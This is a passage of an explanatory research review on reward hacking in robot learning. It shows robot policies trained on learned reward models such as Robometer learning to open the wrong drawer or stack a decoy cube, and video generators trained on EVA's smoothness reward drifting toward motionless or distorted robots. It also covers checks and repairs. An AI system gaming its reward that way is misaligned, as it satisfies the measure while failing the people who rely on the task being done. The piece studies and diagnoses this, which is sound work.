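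The stacking task needed a different comparison. The robot had to place a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby that was either blue or almost the same red. In its demonstrations, half the stacks used the target and half used the decoy, and the policy had learned to pick a cube mostly by its position. If training makes the policy reach for one position more often, it stacks the cube in that position more often and the other cube less often. Additional wrong-object stacks therefore replace correct stacks rather than failed attempts.

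Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the second position. With the near-red decoy, correct stacks scored 0.73 from the second position and 0.55 from the first, and decoy stacks scored 0.67 and 0.52. Luo and colleagues therefore predicted that wrong-object stacks would increase when the decoy was in the second position, but not when the two cubes swapped places. They also predicted no increase when the robot trained with both decoy colours, because Robometer gave blue decoy stacks very low scores and the policy followed the same habit with both colours.

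The table compares average scores before training with the change in wrong-object failures. The comparison score is the average over all attempts for the drawer task and over correct stacks for the stacking task.

| Setting | Wrong-object score | Comparison score | Prediction | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, Robometer | 0.61 | 0.32 | rise (made afterwards) | 14% → 25% |
| Drawer, RoboReward-8B | 0.95 | 0.79 | rise | 14% → 26% |
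| Stacking, near-red decoy in second position | 0.67 | 0.55 | rise | 20% → 69% |
| Stacking, near-red decoy in first position | 0.52 | 0.73 | no rise | 18% → 0% |
| Stacking, decoys of both colours in second position | about 0.45 | 0.67 | no rise | 18% → 0% |

All three stacking predictions were correct. In the two settings without a predicted rise, training with Robometer also increased success to 88% and 84%. With the same reward model, the robot learned the task well in one arrangement of two similar cubes but learned to stack the wrong cube in the other.

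The check's prediction depends heavily on the comparison group. In the last two settings, the averages over all attempts were 0.34 and 0.30, so the drawer rule would have wrongly predicted a rise in both. Using the check therefore requires first understanding which behaviours the policy can exchange for one another. Luo and colleagues worked this out from the starting policy and fixed their stacking predictions before the training runs, which reduces the concern that they chose the comparison group to fit the results.

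The check predicted the right direction in all nine studies of full training, including tests of a repaired reward, and seven of those predictions came before training. It needs 120 to 512 attempts, few enough for a person to label from video, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On the hardware videos recorded before training, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.59, compared with 0.10 for all trials, so the check would have given a warning on real images too.

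The formula is less reliable at predicting the size of a change. It predicted that training with Robometer on the drawer task would raise success by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2 points, close to the increases of 10.0 and 10.2 measured over eight runs. For a reward from a classifier of true outcomes, it predicted a 33-point gain in success, but the measured gain was 16 points. The check also depends on failures that the starting policy already produces, and someone has to name the type of failure in advance.

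Stopping training early does not avoid the problem, because it reduces the gain in success as well as the rise in wrong-object failures. In the runs from the second starting policy, these failures had risen by 2.0 points when success had risen by 3.1, and by 3.8 points when success had risen by 8.4.

### Removing the reward for moving other objects

Robometer can reward a robot for moving the wrong object because something in the scene has moved in the expected way. Luo and colleagues removed that reward by changing the images Robometer sees. After each attempt, the simulator recreates the eight moments that Robometer scores, returns every object the instruction does not name to its starting position, and renders the images again. If the instruction names the middle drawer, the new images show that drawer as the robot left it and the upper drawer in its starting position, even if the robot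 opened it.

On the drawer task, this lowered the average score of wrong-object failures from 0.61 to 0.19 and barely changed the score of successes, from 0.64 to 0.61. Training then raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9, almost the same as training on the true signal. In the stacking arrangement where wrong-object stacks had reached 69%, they disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the real arm, the policies trained this way failed on the wrong drawer in 10.8% of trials, compared with 24.2% after ordinary Robometer training. (The researchers ran these trials after the others, so the order was not fully random.)

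Because these runs used the same reward model as before, they are also good evidence that the increase in wrong-object failures came from Robometer rewarding the movement of other objects, not from a general weakness of learned rewards. Rendering the pictures again without moving anything back did not help. With that reward, the three stacking runs ended with 47 to 91 wrong-object stacks in 128 attempts.

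A simpler rule, which gives no reward if any other object has moved more than 1 mm, failed for a different reason. In 85 of the starting policy's 88 successes, the robot had nudged another drawer at least that far. Training on this rule cut successes from 88 to 25 out of 512.

The repair needs a simulator that can move objects back, so it can't score attempts on a real robot. It ignores side effects instead of penalising them, so a robot that opens both drawers still gets full credit. It also wouldn't catch a gripper that only appears to hold the correct object, since nothing else in the scene has moved.

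As another repair, Luo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 384 simulated drawer attempts with labelled outcomes and multiplied Robometer's score by the classifier's output. With the second starting policy, this combined reward raised success by 15.5 points without increasing wrong-object failures. The classifier alone raised success by 15.8 points, so adding Robometer's score had no measurable benefit.

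This evidence comes from one preprint with two simulated tasks, hardware trials on only one of them, and between one and eight runs per reward. The policies were also specialised for a single task and mostly failed at the start. Their many low-scoring failures pulled the average down, which matters for the drawer result. If a policy already succeeded in 90% of attempts and split the rest equally between wrong-object and clumsy failures, Robometer's average scores for each outcome would give an overall average of about 0.62. That is slightly above the 0.61 for wrong-object failures, so the rule would no longer predict an increase in them. It is not known whether stronger, general-purpose policies develop the same fault.

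### Progress rewards and stalling

In these drawer runs, the robot received its score only at the end. Many developers instead reward progress throughout an attempt, and a robot may then earn more reward by staying near completion than by finishing. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this a semantic trap. The argument is theoretical and does not establish how often real robots do this.

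Their remedy is policy-invariant shaping, which rewards changes in progress in a way that leaves the best policy unchanged. It needs a reliable progress estimate, so Tan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs of moments from about 3,400 hours of video. The model also receives images of the start and the goal, from several cameras. For a forward move, it predicts the share of the remaining work completed, so going from 0.6 to 0.8 counts as +0.5. For a backward move, it predicts the share of earlier progress lost, so going from 0.6 to 0.3 counts as −0.5. Chaining these predictions always keeps the total between 0 and 1, whereas adding up predicted gains can push it outside that range.

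Tan and colleagues also recognise that a policy may wander into unfamiliar situations where the model gives false high scores. They therefore estimate progress once by comparison with the start ($\Phi_F$) and once by comparison with the goal ($\Phi_B$), and trust the result less when the two disagree:

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\alpha\left(\frac{|\Phi_B-\Phi_F|}{\bar\Phi+\epsilon}\right)^{2}\right),$$

where $\bar\Phi$ is the average of the two estimates, $\alpha$ sets how strict the test is and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. With $\alpha = 5$, estimates of 0.62 and 0.58 get a weight of 0.98, while estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 get a weight below 0.01. In the second case, the recorded progress hardly changes. Because shaping rewards only changes, the robot then gains almost nothing from the suspicious state.

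This test catches errors on which the two estimates differ. If a reward model treats the upper and middle drawers as equivalent in both comparisons, the estimates will agree and the false progress will get full weight. A goal image shows which drawer should be open, which may help a model that handles words poorly, but confirming this would require a test on wrong-object failures.

Robometer's published recipe for online training avoids stalling in a different way. As Luo and colleagues describe it, the robot loses 1 point per step and gets back its predicted progress, a number between 0 and 1. A robot that stalls at a predicted progress of 0.9 therefore loses 0.1 points per step. The attempt ends, and the losses stop, when Robometer's estimated probability of success passes 0.6.

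The recipe gives the robot an incentive to finish, but it also makes the success detector more important. On attempts by drawer policies trained on Robometer in the fixed-network set-up, the detector fired for 89% of wrong-object failures and only 73% of successes. It also fired earlier on those failures, at step 236 on average, compared with step 295 for successes. If predicted progress is 0.6, the robot loses 0.4 points per step, so ending 59 steps sooner avoids losing about 24 points.

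When Luo and colleagues trained three drawer policies on the recipe's total reward, success rose by 5.7 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points. They gave this reward at the end of each attempt instead of step by step, so the experiment tests which behaviour the recipe rewards but not how it would guide learning within an attempt. The experiment still shows that a reward can discourage stalling while encouraging the wrong action.

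### Gains in success and what they leave uncounted

Learned rewards have improved robot policies in several other experiments. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned policies on three tasks from Robomimic, a set of simulated manipulation problems. Policies trained on a learned progress score did almost as well as those trained on the simulator's true reward, and it made little difference whether the score was continuous or had five levels. Policies trained on a learned yes-or-no judgement of success did much worse. On a real robot, rewards from RoboReward-8B led to a higher success rate than rewards from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a general model for robotics, but a lower one than rewards from people.

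Liang and colleagues report that policies trained with Robometer's help succeeded 2.4 to 4.5 times as often as those trained with the best alternative in each application. Readers can infer little about the remaining failures from these ratios, since rises from 10% to 24% and from 20% to 90% would both fit the reported range. Liang and colleagues had noticed that RoboReward gave high scores to failures involving the wrong object, and the drawer experiment later revealed the same fault in Robometer.

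Wu and colleagues compared several progress rewards from the same starting point. They trained a general robot policy on ManiSkill3, a simulated benchmark, for 30 rounds of PPO. The ± figures are standard deviations over five evaluations of a single trained policy.

| Reward used in training | Success |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% ± 3.3 |
| TOPReward | 51.1% ± 1.6 |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% ± 1.9 |
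| Robometer-4B | 57.4% ± 1.2 |
| Wu and colleagues' progress score | 58.9% ± 2.2 |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% ± 1.9 |

These differences are too small to rank the reward models with one training run each. In the drawer experiment, five runs on the same true signal raised success by between 11.7 and 17.6 points, a spread of almost six points from chance alone. The drop under TOPReward, which estimates progress from a general model's probability of answering "true", is larger than the gain under the best learned reward. The drop could come from reward hacking or from a reward too noisy to learn from. Telling which would require knowing whether TOPReward's own score rose during training.

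Wu and colleagues use the progress score itself as the reward, rather than the change in it, which can reward a policy for hovering near completion instead of finishing. They queried the model every ten steps and repeated its score in between. Success rates still rose, perhaps because training was short or because the policy could easily finish the task. Counting the attempts that reached a high score and then stayed there unfinished would show whether stalling increased, but Wu and colleagues report only success rates for the trained policies.

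In a related check on 80 attempts, they compared the progress score with the simulator's own signals. The AUROC was 0.874 for attempts by the starting policy and 0.950 for attempts by the trained one. Agreement should have fallen if training had taught the robot to fool the score on a large scale, so this is some evidence against widespread hacking. However, an overall AUROC can miss one deceptive kind of failure, as it did for the drawer.

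A robot could in principle exploit another reward in the same experiments by moving back and forth. This reward gives +1 if the current frame looks closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it looks further away, whatever the size of the change. A robot that advances slowly over three comparisons and retreats quickly in one earns 3 − 1 = 2 points and ends where it started, much like the bicycle that rode in circles. The success rate with this reward was 56.6%, about the same as before training. Wu and colleagues do not report whether such cycles occurred. Adding their three rewards together gave a success rate of 55.3%, lower than with any of them alone.

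For real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress score to choose training examples instead of rewarding actions. They recorded 60 attempts per task, duplicated those with high scores, cut others off shortly after their best moment and discarded the worst. The robot then learned by imitating what remained. The table shows how often the robot succeeded in 60 test trials and includes a version that used Qwen3-VL, a general vision-language model, to score the same attempts.

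| Task | Before | Selected by Qwen3-VL | Selected by Wu and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Can onto cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open a drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull out a tissue | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

With 60 trials on each side, differences of up to about 18 points can arise by chance, so the gains for the can and the drawer are uncertain on their own. The tissue result is too large to be chance, and so is Qwen3-VL's effect on the drawer, which shows how much harm a poor judge can do in a single round of selection.

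Zhang and colleagues caution in their survey that better policy performance does not prove that a reward measures progress faithfully, since exploration, resets and the policy's design also affect performance. A very high success rate does limit how much reward hacking can be occurring. Tan and colleagues adapted their reward model to a new task with one demonstration and raised success from near zero to 95% in about 150 attempts, roughly an hour of robot time. If success was judged independently, at most 5% of attempts can be wrong-object failures. Successes with unwanted side effects, such as a second open drawer, would still go unnoticed.

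Lower success rates leave much more room for hidden failures. In Wu and colleagues' drawer task, 23 of the 60 trials still failed after training, and they do not report what the robot did in those trials. Sorting 23 videos by what the robot had pulled open would take a few minutes.

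## Rewards computed on robot actions

Robometer and the other judges in the drawer experiment score pictures. A developer can instead compute a reward from joint angles or motor commands, which stay the same when a shadow falls across the gripper. The failures seen with video-level rewards could still carry over. The new reward may also have a trivial solution, such as an arm that never moves. If a network infers the commands from a generated video, the generator may learn to produce videos that lead to wrong commands. A fault that a model learned from a video-level reward may also persist when a robot acts on the model's output.

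### EVA's reward for smooth motion

EVA is meant for robots that plan by generating video. A generator produces a video of the robot carrying out an instruction, and EVA's inverse dynamics model turns the video into joint commands for the robot to execute. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aligning Video World Models with Executable Robot Actions via Inverse Dynamics Rewards* that the video can look convincing even when the arm bends in the wrong place or jumps between frames. The inverse dynamics model then produces jerky or impossible commands, which EVA's reward penalises.

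From the decoded joint positions they calculate velocity $v$, acceleration $a$ and jerk $j$. The penalty is

$$P = \lambda_j\,\mathbb{E}_t[H(j_t)] + \lambda_a\,\mathbb{E}_t[H(a_t)] + \lambda_v\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\max(|v_t|-v_{\max},0)^2\big] + \lambda_l\,\mathbb{E}_t\big[\max(|a_t|-a_{\max},0)^2\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_t$ is an average over the clip and the $\lambda$s are weights. The last two terms apply only when the motion exceeds the robot's limits. $H$ is the Huber loss, which equals $\tfrac12x^2$ up to a threshold $\delta$ and $\delta(|x|-\tfrac12\delta)$ beyond it, so one very large error does not swamp everything else. The reward is then

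$$R = \left(1+\frac{P}{P_0}\right)^{-\gamma},$$

where $P_0$ is a typical penalty for the generator before this training and $\gamma$ sets how fast the reward falls. (The paper's example scores, 7.94 for a clean video and 3.04 for a distorted one, must be on another scale, because this formula cannot exceed 1.)

An example with invented values shows what the formula favours. One joint is measured every 0.1 seconds and stays within its limits. The thresholds are 1 for acceleration and 10 for jerk, the weights are 1 and 0.01, and $P_0$ and $\gamma$ are both 1.

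| Motion | Joint position in radians | Penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Steady drift | 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half-sized reach | 0, 0.005, 0.015, 0.025, 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Reach | 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| Reach with one misdrawn frame | 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.05, 0.06 | 3.50 | 0.22 |

In the full reach, the joint moves at 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 radians per second. Its accelerations are 1, 0 and −1, and both jerk values are −10. The Huber losses average 0.33 for acceleration and 50 for jerk, so the penalty is 0.33 + 0.01 × 50 = 0.83.

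The reward works as intended in the last row, where a single bad frame lowers the score by more than half. But an arm that stays still or drifts steadily in any direction gets the best possible score, just as still and floating objects satisfied the Newtonian penalty on optical flow. Making a movement smaller also raises the score. The formula doesn't include the instruction or any object, so a robot that lifts a cup gets the same reward as one that makes the same movement beside the cup.

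### What improved

Wang, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned a video generator on 1,050 demonstrations of 21 two-armed tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark. They then trained it on the EVA reward with GRPO, using groups of eight videos. Success in the simulator rose from 45.81% to 52.29% (from 481 to 549 of 1,050 attempts, with 50 attempts per task). An earlier version of the paper, with 20 attempts per task, had reported nearly the same gain, from 46.2% to 52.6%, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a lucky set of test scenes.

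The gain varied by task. In 50 attempts at each, successes at turning a switch rose from 23 to 30, but successes at stamping a seal fell from 13 to 8. On a real two-armed robot, successes summed across tasks rose from 51 to 64 in 100 trials of familiar tasks, and from 42 to 60 in 100 trials of new ones. Trials that ended in a safety stop counted as failures, so smoother motion could have raised these counts even without a better understanding of the task.

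Success in the simulator and on the real robot was judged without using the reward, so both are independent measures of the goal. Human ratings show where the improvement came from. Raters saw one video for each of 210 prompts, without knowing which generator had made it.

| What raters checked | Before EVA training | After |
|---|---|---|
| The arm keeps its shape and does not jump | 70.5% | 91.4% |
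| Contacts and object motion are plausible | 83.3% | 86.2% |
| The video follows the instruction | 90.5% | 89.5% |
| All of these, with the task completed | 68.1% | 83.8% |

The large gain is in the property that the reward measures. The reward does not measure instruction following, and the number of videos that followed the instruction changed by two out of 210. A generator that had learned to keep the robot still would have followed instructions much less often, so the version that Wang, Liu and colleagues evaluated had not learned to do this.

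### What happened when training continued

Early and midway through training, higher rewards generally came with more plausible arms and more successes. After prolonged training, however, Wang, Liu and colleagues occasionally saw bad videos that scored highly. In some, the robot stayed nearly motionless and never did the task. In others, it handled objects in impossible ways, or its arm segments had the wrong lengths. They call this reward hacking and attribute it to the reward, which focuses on smooth, feasible motion and leaves out task completion.

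The formula's weakness does not prove that training exploited it, and the paper shows examples of these videos but gives no rate for them. Wang, Liu and colleagues report that the generator made similar mistakes before EVA training, including deformed arms, impossible contacts and videos that make no progress towards the goal. To tell whether training exploited the weakness, one could compare the share of nearly motionless videos before EVA training, at the chosen stopping point and after prolonged training. Anyone who has saved these three versions of the generator could measure this with the existing decoder, because a motionless arm is easy to detect from joint positions.

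Several things could have delayed the collapse. The generator had learned from demonstrations in which the robot always moves, so it probably produced few motionless videos at first. If one in 1,000 was motionless, fewer than 1% of groups of eight would contain one for GRPO to reinforce. But almost any group contains some slightly smaller or slower movements, so training could approach stillness gradually even if the generator produced no motionless videos at the start.

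Training was also short, taking 136 optimisation steps in simulation and 46 for the real robot. It changed only a small set of weights added to the original network.

The KL penalty probably did little. Its coefficient was 0.004, and under the formula for KL-regularised training, running to convergence would multiply a video's probability relative to one with a reward 0.1 lower by $e^{0.1/0.004} = e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. A penalty this weak can slow the early updates but hardly changes the final result. Wang, Liu and colleagues instead relied on stopping early and choosing a checkpoint by looking at the videos and executing the commands. This protection works only because they could measure success separately from the reward.

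### When the decoder misses a distorted robot

Wang, Liu and colleagues expected severe visual errors to be detectable from the robot's commands, because such errors usually lead to jittery or out-of-range commands. Arms whose segments change length are an exception. Joint commands specify angles, not lengths, so an arm that stretches as it reaches can still produce a smooth sequence. Suppose the real arm reaches 60 cm when straight, and the video stretches it to 66 cm so that the gripper touches a cup. The robot will execute the same angles and stop 6 cm short.

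Here training found videos that the decoder scored well for the wrong reason, without anyone setting out to attack it. The decoder's design leaves room for other errors of this kind. For each visual feature, it computes a map $F$ of how strongly the feature appears at each place in the image, and turns the map into a single position:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{F_{ij}}}{\sum_{i',j'}e^{F_{i'j'}}}, \qquad (x,y) = \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,(i,j).$$

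The weights $p_{ij}$ always add up to 1, so the calculation returns a position even if the feature is faint or missing. For a flat map, the position is the centre of the image. If part of the arm faded slowly out of a video, its computed position could slide smoothly towards the centre, and the joint angles inferred from it might stay smooth as well. This possibility follows from the formula, but Wang, Liu and colleagues do not show an example of it.

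In tests on recordings, 98.6% of the decoder's predictions were within 0.05 radians of the true value, and executing them completed the task in 89.5% of attempts. The paper presents these results as proof that the decoder can be trusted as a reward. However, a generator in training can produce videos with stretched or fading arms, which do not appear in recordings, so the tests don't show how accurate the decoder is on such videos.

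A rough calculation suggests that some performance is lost between the generated video and the robot's actions. Raters found 83.8% of the trained generator's videos perfect. If the decoder did as well on those videos as on recordings, about 75% of attempts would succeed (0.838 × 0.895), but only 52% did. The two tests used different scenes, and long tasks required several videos in a row, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, many of the extra failures may come from errors that raters missed or from how the decoder handles generated frames.

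The generator may have learned the quirks of one decoder. The 6.5-point gain in success is real, because the simulator measured the outcome, but the same decoder supplied the reward and produced the commands that the robot executed, so part of the gain could depend on that decoder. Executing the same videos with a second decoder that played no part in the reward would test this, because a gain that relied on the first decoder's quirks should shrink.

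Back-propagating the reward through the decoder would make the reward easier to hack than it is under GRPO, because training on the gradient could produce pixel changes that smooth the inferred motion but are too faint for a person to see.

### Matching actions given in advance

EVA's reward has no particular motion to compare with, which is why stillness satisfies it. Ye, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Inverse Rewards for World Model Post-training*, used a decoder differently. Their method, RLIR, trains world models of the video game Minecraft, which receive a list of keyboard and mouse actions and draw what the player would see. A decoder infers the actions from the generated frames, and the reward is the share of frames where the inferred action $\hat a_i$ equals the given action $a_i$:

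$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\hat a_i = a_i].$$

Suppose the player is meant to walk for 12 of 15 frames and do nothing for the other three. If the decoder infers no action from a frozen video, that video matches only the three idle frames and scores 0.2, while a video that shows the walk can score 1. A frozen video gets the highest score only if the player was meant to do nothing. Ye, He and colleagues had also removed static scenes from the training data because the decoder could not process them, which eliminated most cases in which a frozen video would have scored well.

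The RLIR paper compares RLIR with two video-level rewards on two world models, MineWorld and NFD. It measures action-following with an F1 score, which combines the share of the given actions that the decoder recovers with the share of its predictions that are correct.

| Reward | Action-following, MineWorld | Action-following, NFD | Image quality, MineWorld | Image quality, NFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
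| None | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.677 | 0.692 |
| Pixel match with real video | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| VideoAlign | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.669 | 0.689 |
| RLIR | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.678 | 0.688 |

Rewarding pixel similarity made the videos darker. Part of the training data was dark, so a generator could raise its reward by darkening every frame instead of getting the motion right, according to Ye, He and colleagues. They describe RLIR's reward as largely unaffected by brightness because the decoder tracks the player's actions. Under RLIR, the score for the amount of motion in the video changed by at most 0.01, so motion did not collapse.

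The action-following figures are not fully independent of the reward, because the decoder that measured them appears to be the one that supplied it. Other measures also improved, including the Fréchet Video Distance, which fell from 231 to 207 for MineWorld and from 184 to 180 for NFD. Human raters preferred the RLIR videos, though they saw only ten per model.

A generator trained with RLIR could score higher on action-following than real gameplay, which scored 0.87, although Ye, He and colleagues treat that score as the highest RLIR can reach. Real video scores below 1 because the decoder sometimes confuses similar actions, such as walking forward and sprinting. A generator that exaggerated sprinting could make it easier to recognise than it is in the game, and so score above real video. The trained models stayed below 0.87. A higher score would be a useful warning that the generator was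 tailoring its video to the decoder.

Robot commands are continuous, so a reward for robots would probably measure the distance from the commanded motion instead of requiring an exact match. It would then have the same weakness that distance-based rewards showed with collisions in PhysRVG. If a joint should turn by 10 degrees, a generator whose average error is larger than that scores better by leaving the joint still. A fixed target therefore rules out stillness only if the generator is already fairly accurate.

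### A fixed action that still favoured frozen video

In *PAVXploreRL*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a world model that generates video of the results of robot commands. Most robot recordings show successes, so they also trained it on commands they had altered by shifting movements in time by up to 0.6 seconds, scaling them by up to 15% or adding a slow drift. Nobody had filmed the results of the altered commands, so there was no real video to compare the generated video with.

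For these cases they retrained part of V-JEPA 2 on robot data. From the features of the opening frame $I_0$ and the commands $A$, its predictor $Q$ estimates the features of the coming frames. The generated video $\hat I$ scores higher the closer its features $E(\hat I)$ are to that estimate:

$$r(A) = -\big\lVert E(\hat I) - Q(E(I_0), A)\big\rVert_1 .$$

This reward looks at pictures, but the commands fix what the pictures should show. Even so, it favoured clean, static videos. As a remedy, Wang, Wang and colleagues had the predictor make a second estimate for a command $A_0$ to do nothing, and penalised videos that resembled it:

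$$r = r(A) - \lambda\, r(A_0).$$

They tested different values of $\lambda$ on 12 versions of each clip, including the real video, the world model's own output, and noisy, shortened, slowed and frozen copies. Choosing at random would put the real video first 8% of the time.

| $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real video scored highest | 0% | 11% | 39% | 67% | 82% | 67% |

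Without the added term, the real video never ranked first. An invented example shows how this can happen even though the commands are known. Suppose the real video differs from the prediction by 6 units, all from details nobody could foresee, such as the exact folds of a moved cloth. A frozen video has no new details and differs by only 4 units, all from the missing robot motion, so it is closer to the prediction than the real video.

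The real video differs from the do-nothing prediction in both respects, by a total of 10 units, while the frozen video doesn't differ from it at all. With $\lambda$ = 0.8, the real video scores −6 + 0.8 × 10 = 2 and the frozen video scores −4. The example also suggests why $\lambda$ = 1 did worse than 0.8. At $\lambda$ = 1, random noise that makes a video differ equally from both predictions cancels out, so the reward no longer penalises it.

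Wang, Wang and colleagues also trained the world model for 1,000 steps with and without the added term. This is a good test of whether training exploits a known weakness, and for the most part it did not. The error in the motion, measured by optical flow, fell from 0.346 before this training to 0.310 with the term and 0.328 without it, so the flawed reward still improved the motion, but by less. A generator hacking this reward should have reduced the distance from V-JEPA 2's predictions, but without the term that distance rose from 0.379 to 0.409.

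This reward probably did limited damage because it applied to only about a tenth of the training examples. For the rest, the reward came from comparing the generated video with a real one, and a frozen video scores badly on that. A reward that ranks frozen clips above every real one in a test can therefore do limited harm when it is a small part of a larger reward.

### Effort penalties and standing still

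Developers who train walking robots often subtract penalties from the reward for effort and for abrupt changes in commands, because violent motion wears out motors and rarely works outside the simulator. A robot can avoid most of these penalties by holding one pose. Whether training settles on this behavior depends on what the robot can already do.

Suppose the reward is speed in metres per second minus a penalty for effort. Standing still earns 0. A good walk at 1 metre per second with a penalty of 0.4 earns 0.6, so walking is the best policy. But a robot at the start of training can only stagger. If it covers 0.1 metres per second with a penalty of 0.3, it earns −0.2, so it learns to move less. Standing still is then a local optimum, where every small change to the policy lowers the reward even though a much better policy exists.

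One remedy is to start with a weak penalty and strengthen it once the robot can walk. At a tenth of its full weight, the penalty on staggering is 0.03, so staggering earns 0.07, more than standing does. The good walk still earns 0.6 after the penalty reaches full strength.

Rewarding a target speed does not remove the problem by itself. A typical reward of this kind is $e^{-(v-v^*)^2/0.25}$, where $v$ is the robot's speed and $v^*$ is the target. With a target of 1 metre per second, standing still earns 0.02 and staggering earns 0.04, a gain too small to offset even the weakened effort penalty. Starting with a target of 0.2 metres per second raises the gain from staggering to 0.11, which is enough to offset the penalty.

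This failure resembles EVA's motionless videos but has a different cause. EVA's reward scores stillness highest, so more thorough optimisation makes the problem worse. In the walking example, the reward ranks the policies correctly but the search gets stuck, so better exploration fixes the problem. The search also got stuck with Popov and colleagues' robot arm, which kept holding its Lego brick because letting go meant temporarily losing the grasping reward.

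### From a flawed picture to a moving robot

A policy that chooses its own commands can carry a fault learned from a video-level reward over to a real robot. Robometer training, for example, made a real arm pull out the wrong drawer more often. When a generator produces the plan and a decoder supplies the commands, the effect on the robot should depend on which fault it is.

If the arm does not move in the video, the decoder infers constant joint positions and the robot stands still. If the generator draws the arm reaching for the wrong object, the robot will reach for the wrong object. A ball that changes colour after a collision does not change the arm's path, so it should do no harm in that clip. The effect of a vanishing object is harder to predict. If a cup disappears while the arm is carrying it, the commands may still work if the drawn arm keeps moving as though it held the cup, but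 not if the cup's absence makes it stop or drift away.

In long tasks, new camera images limit some of this damage. EVA's generator starts each video from the four most recent real frames, so a cup that vanished from one video is back at the start of the next. But a generator that had learned to draw motionless robots would still do so in every video. To measure these effects directly, one could train one generator on a video judge such as VideoAlign and a copy on EVA's reward, decode both generators' videos into actions with the same network, and compare what the robot does.

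The table lists the documented patterns and any evidence of them under rewards that use actions. "Shown" means researchers observed the pattern, whether or not they counted how often it occurred.

| Pattern | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Robot hardly moves | Shown in examples | High-scoring videos after prolonged EVA training |
| Objects behave impossibly when handled | Shown in examples | The same EVA training |
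| Robot's body changes shape | Shown in examples | The same EVA training, with segment lengths that joint angles do not record |
| Frozen video outscores real video | Shown in a test of the reward | PAVXploreRL without its added term, though training brought no measured collapse |
| Robot acts on the wrong object | Possible | EVA's formula contains neither the instruction nor the object, and the result on a real arm came from a video-level reward |
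| Object vanishes or changes colour | Possible | EVA's formula scores only the robot's motion |
| Generator exaggerates actions for the decoder | Possible | RLIR can reward a video above real gameplay, but its trained models stayed below that level |
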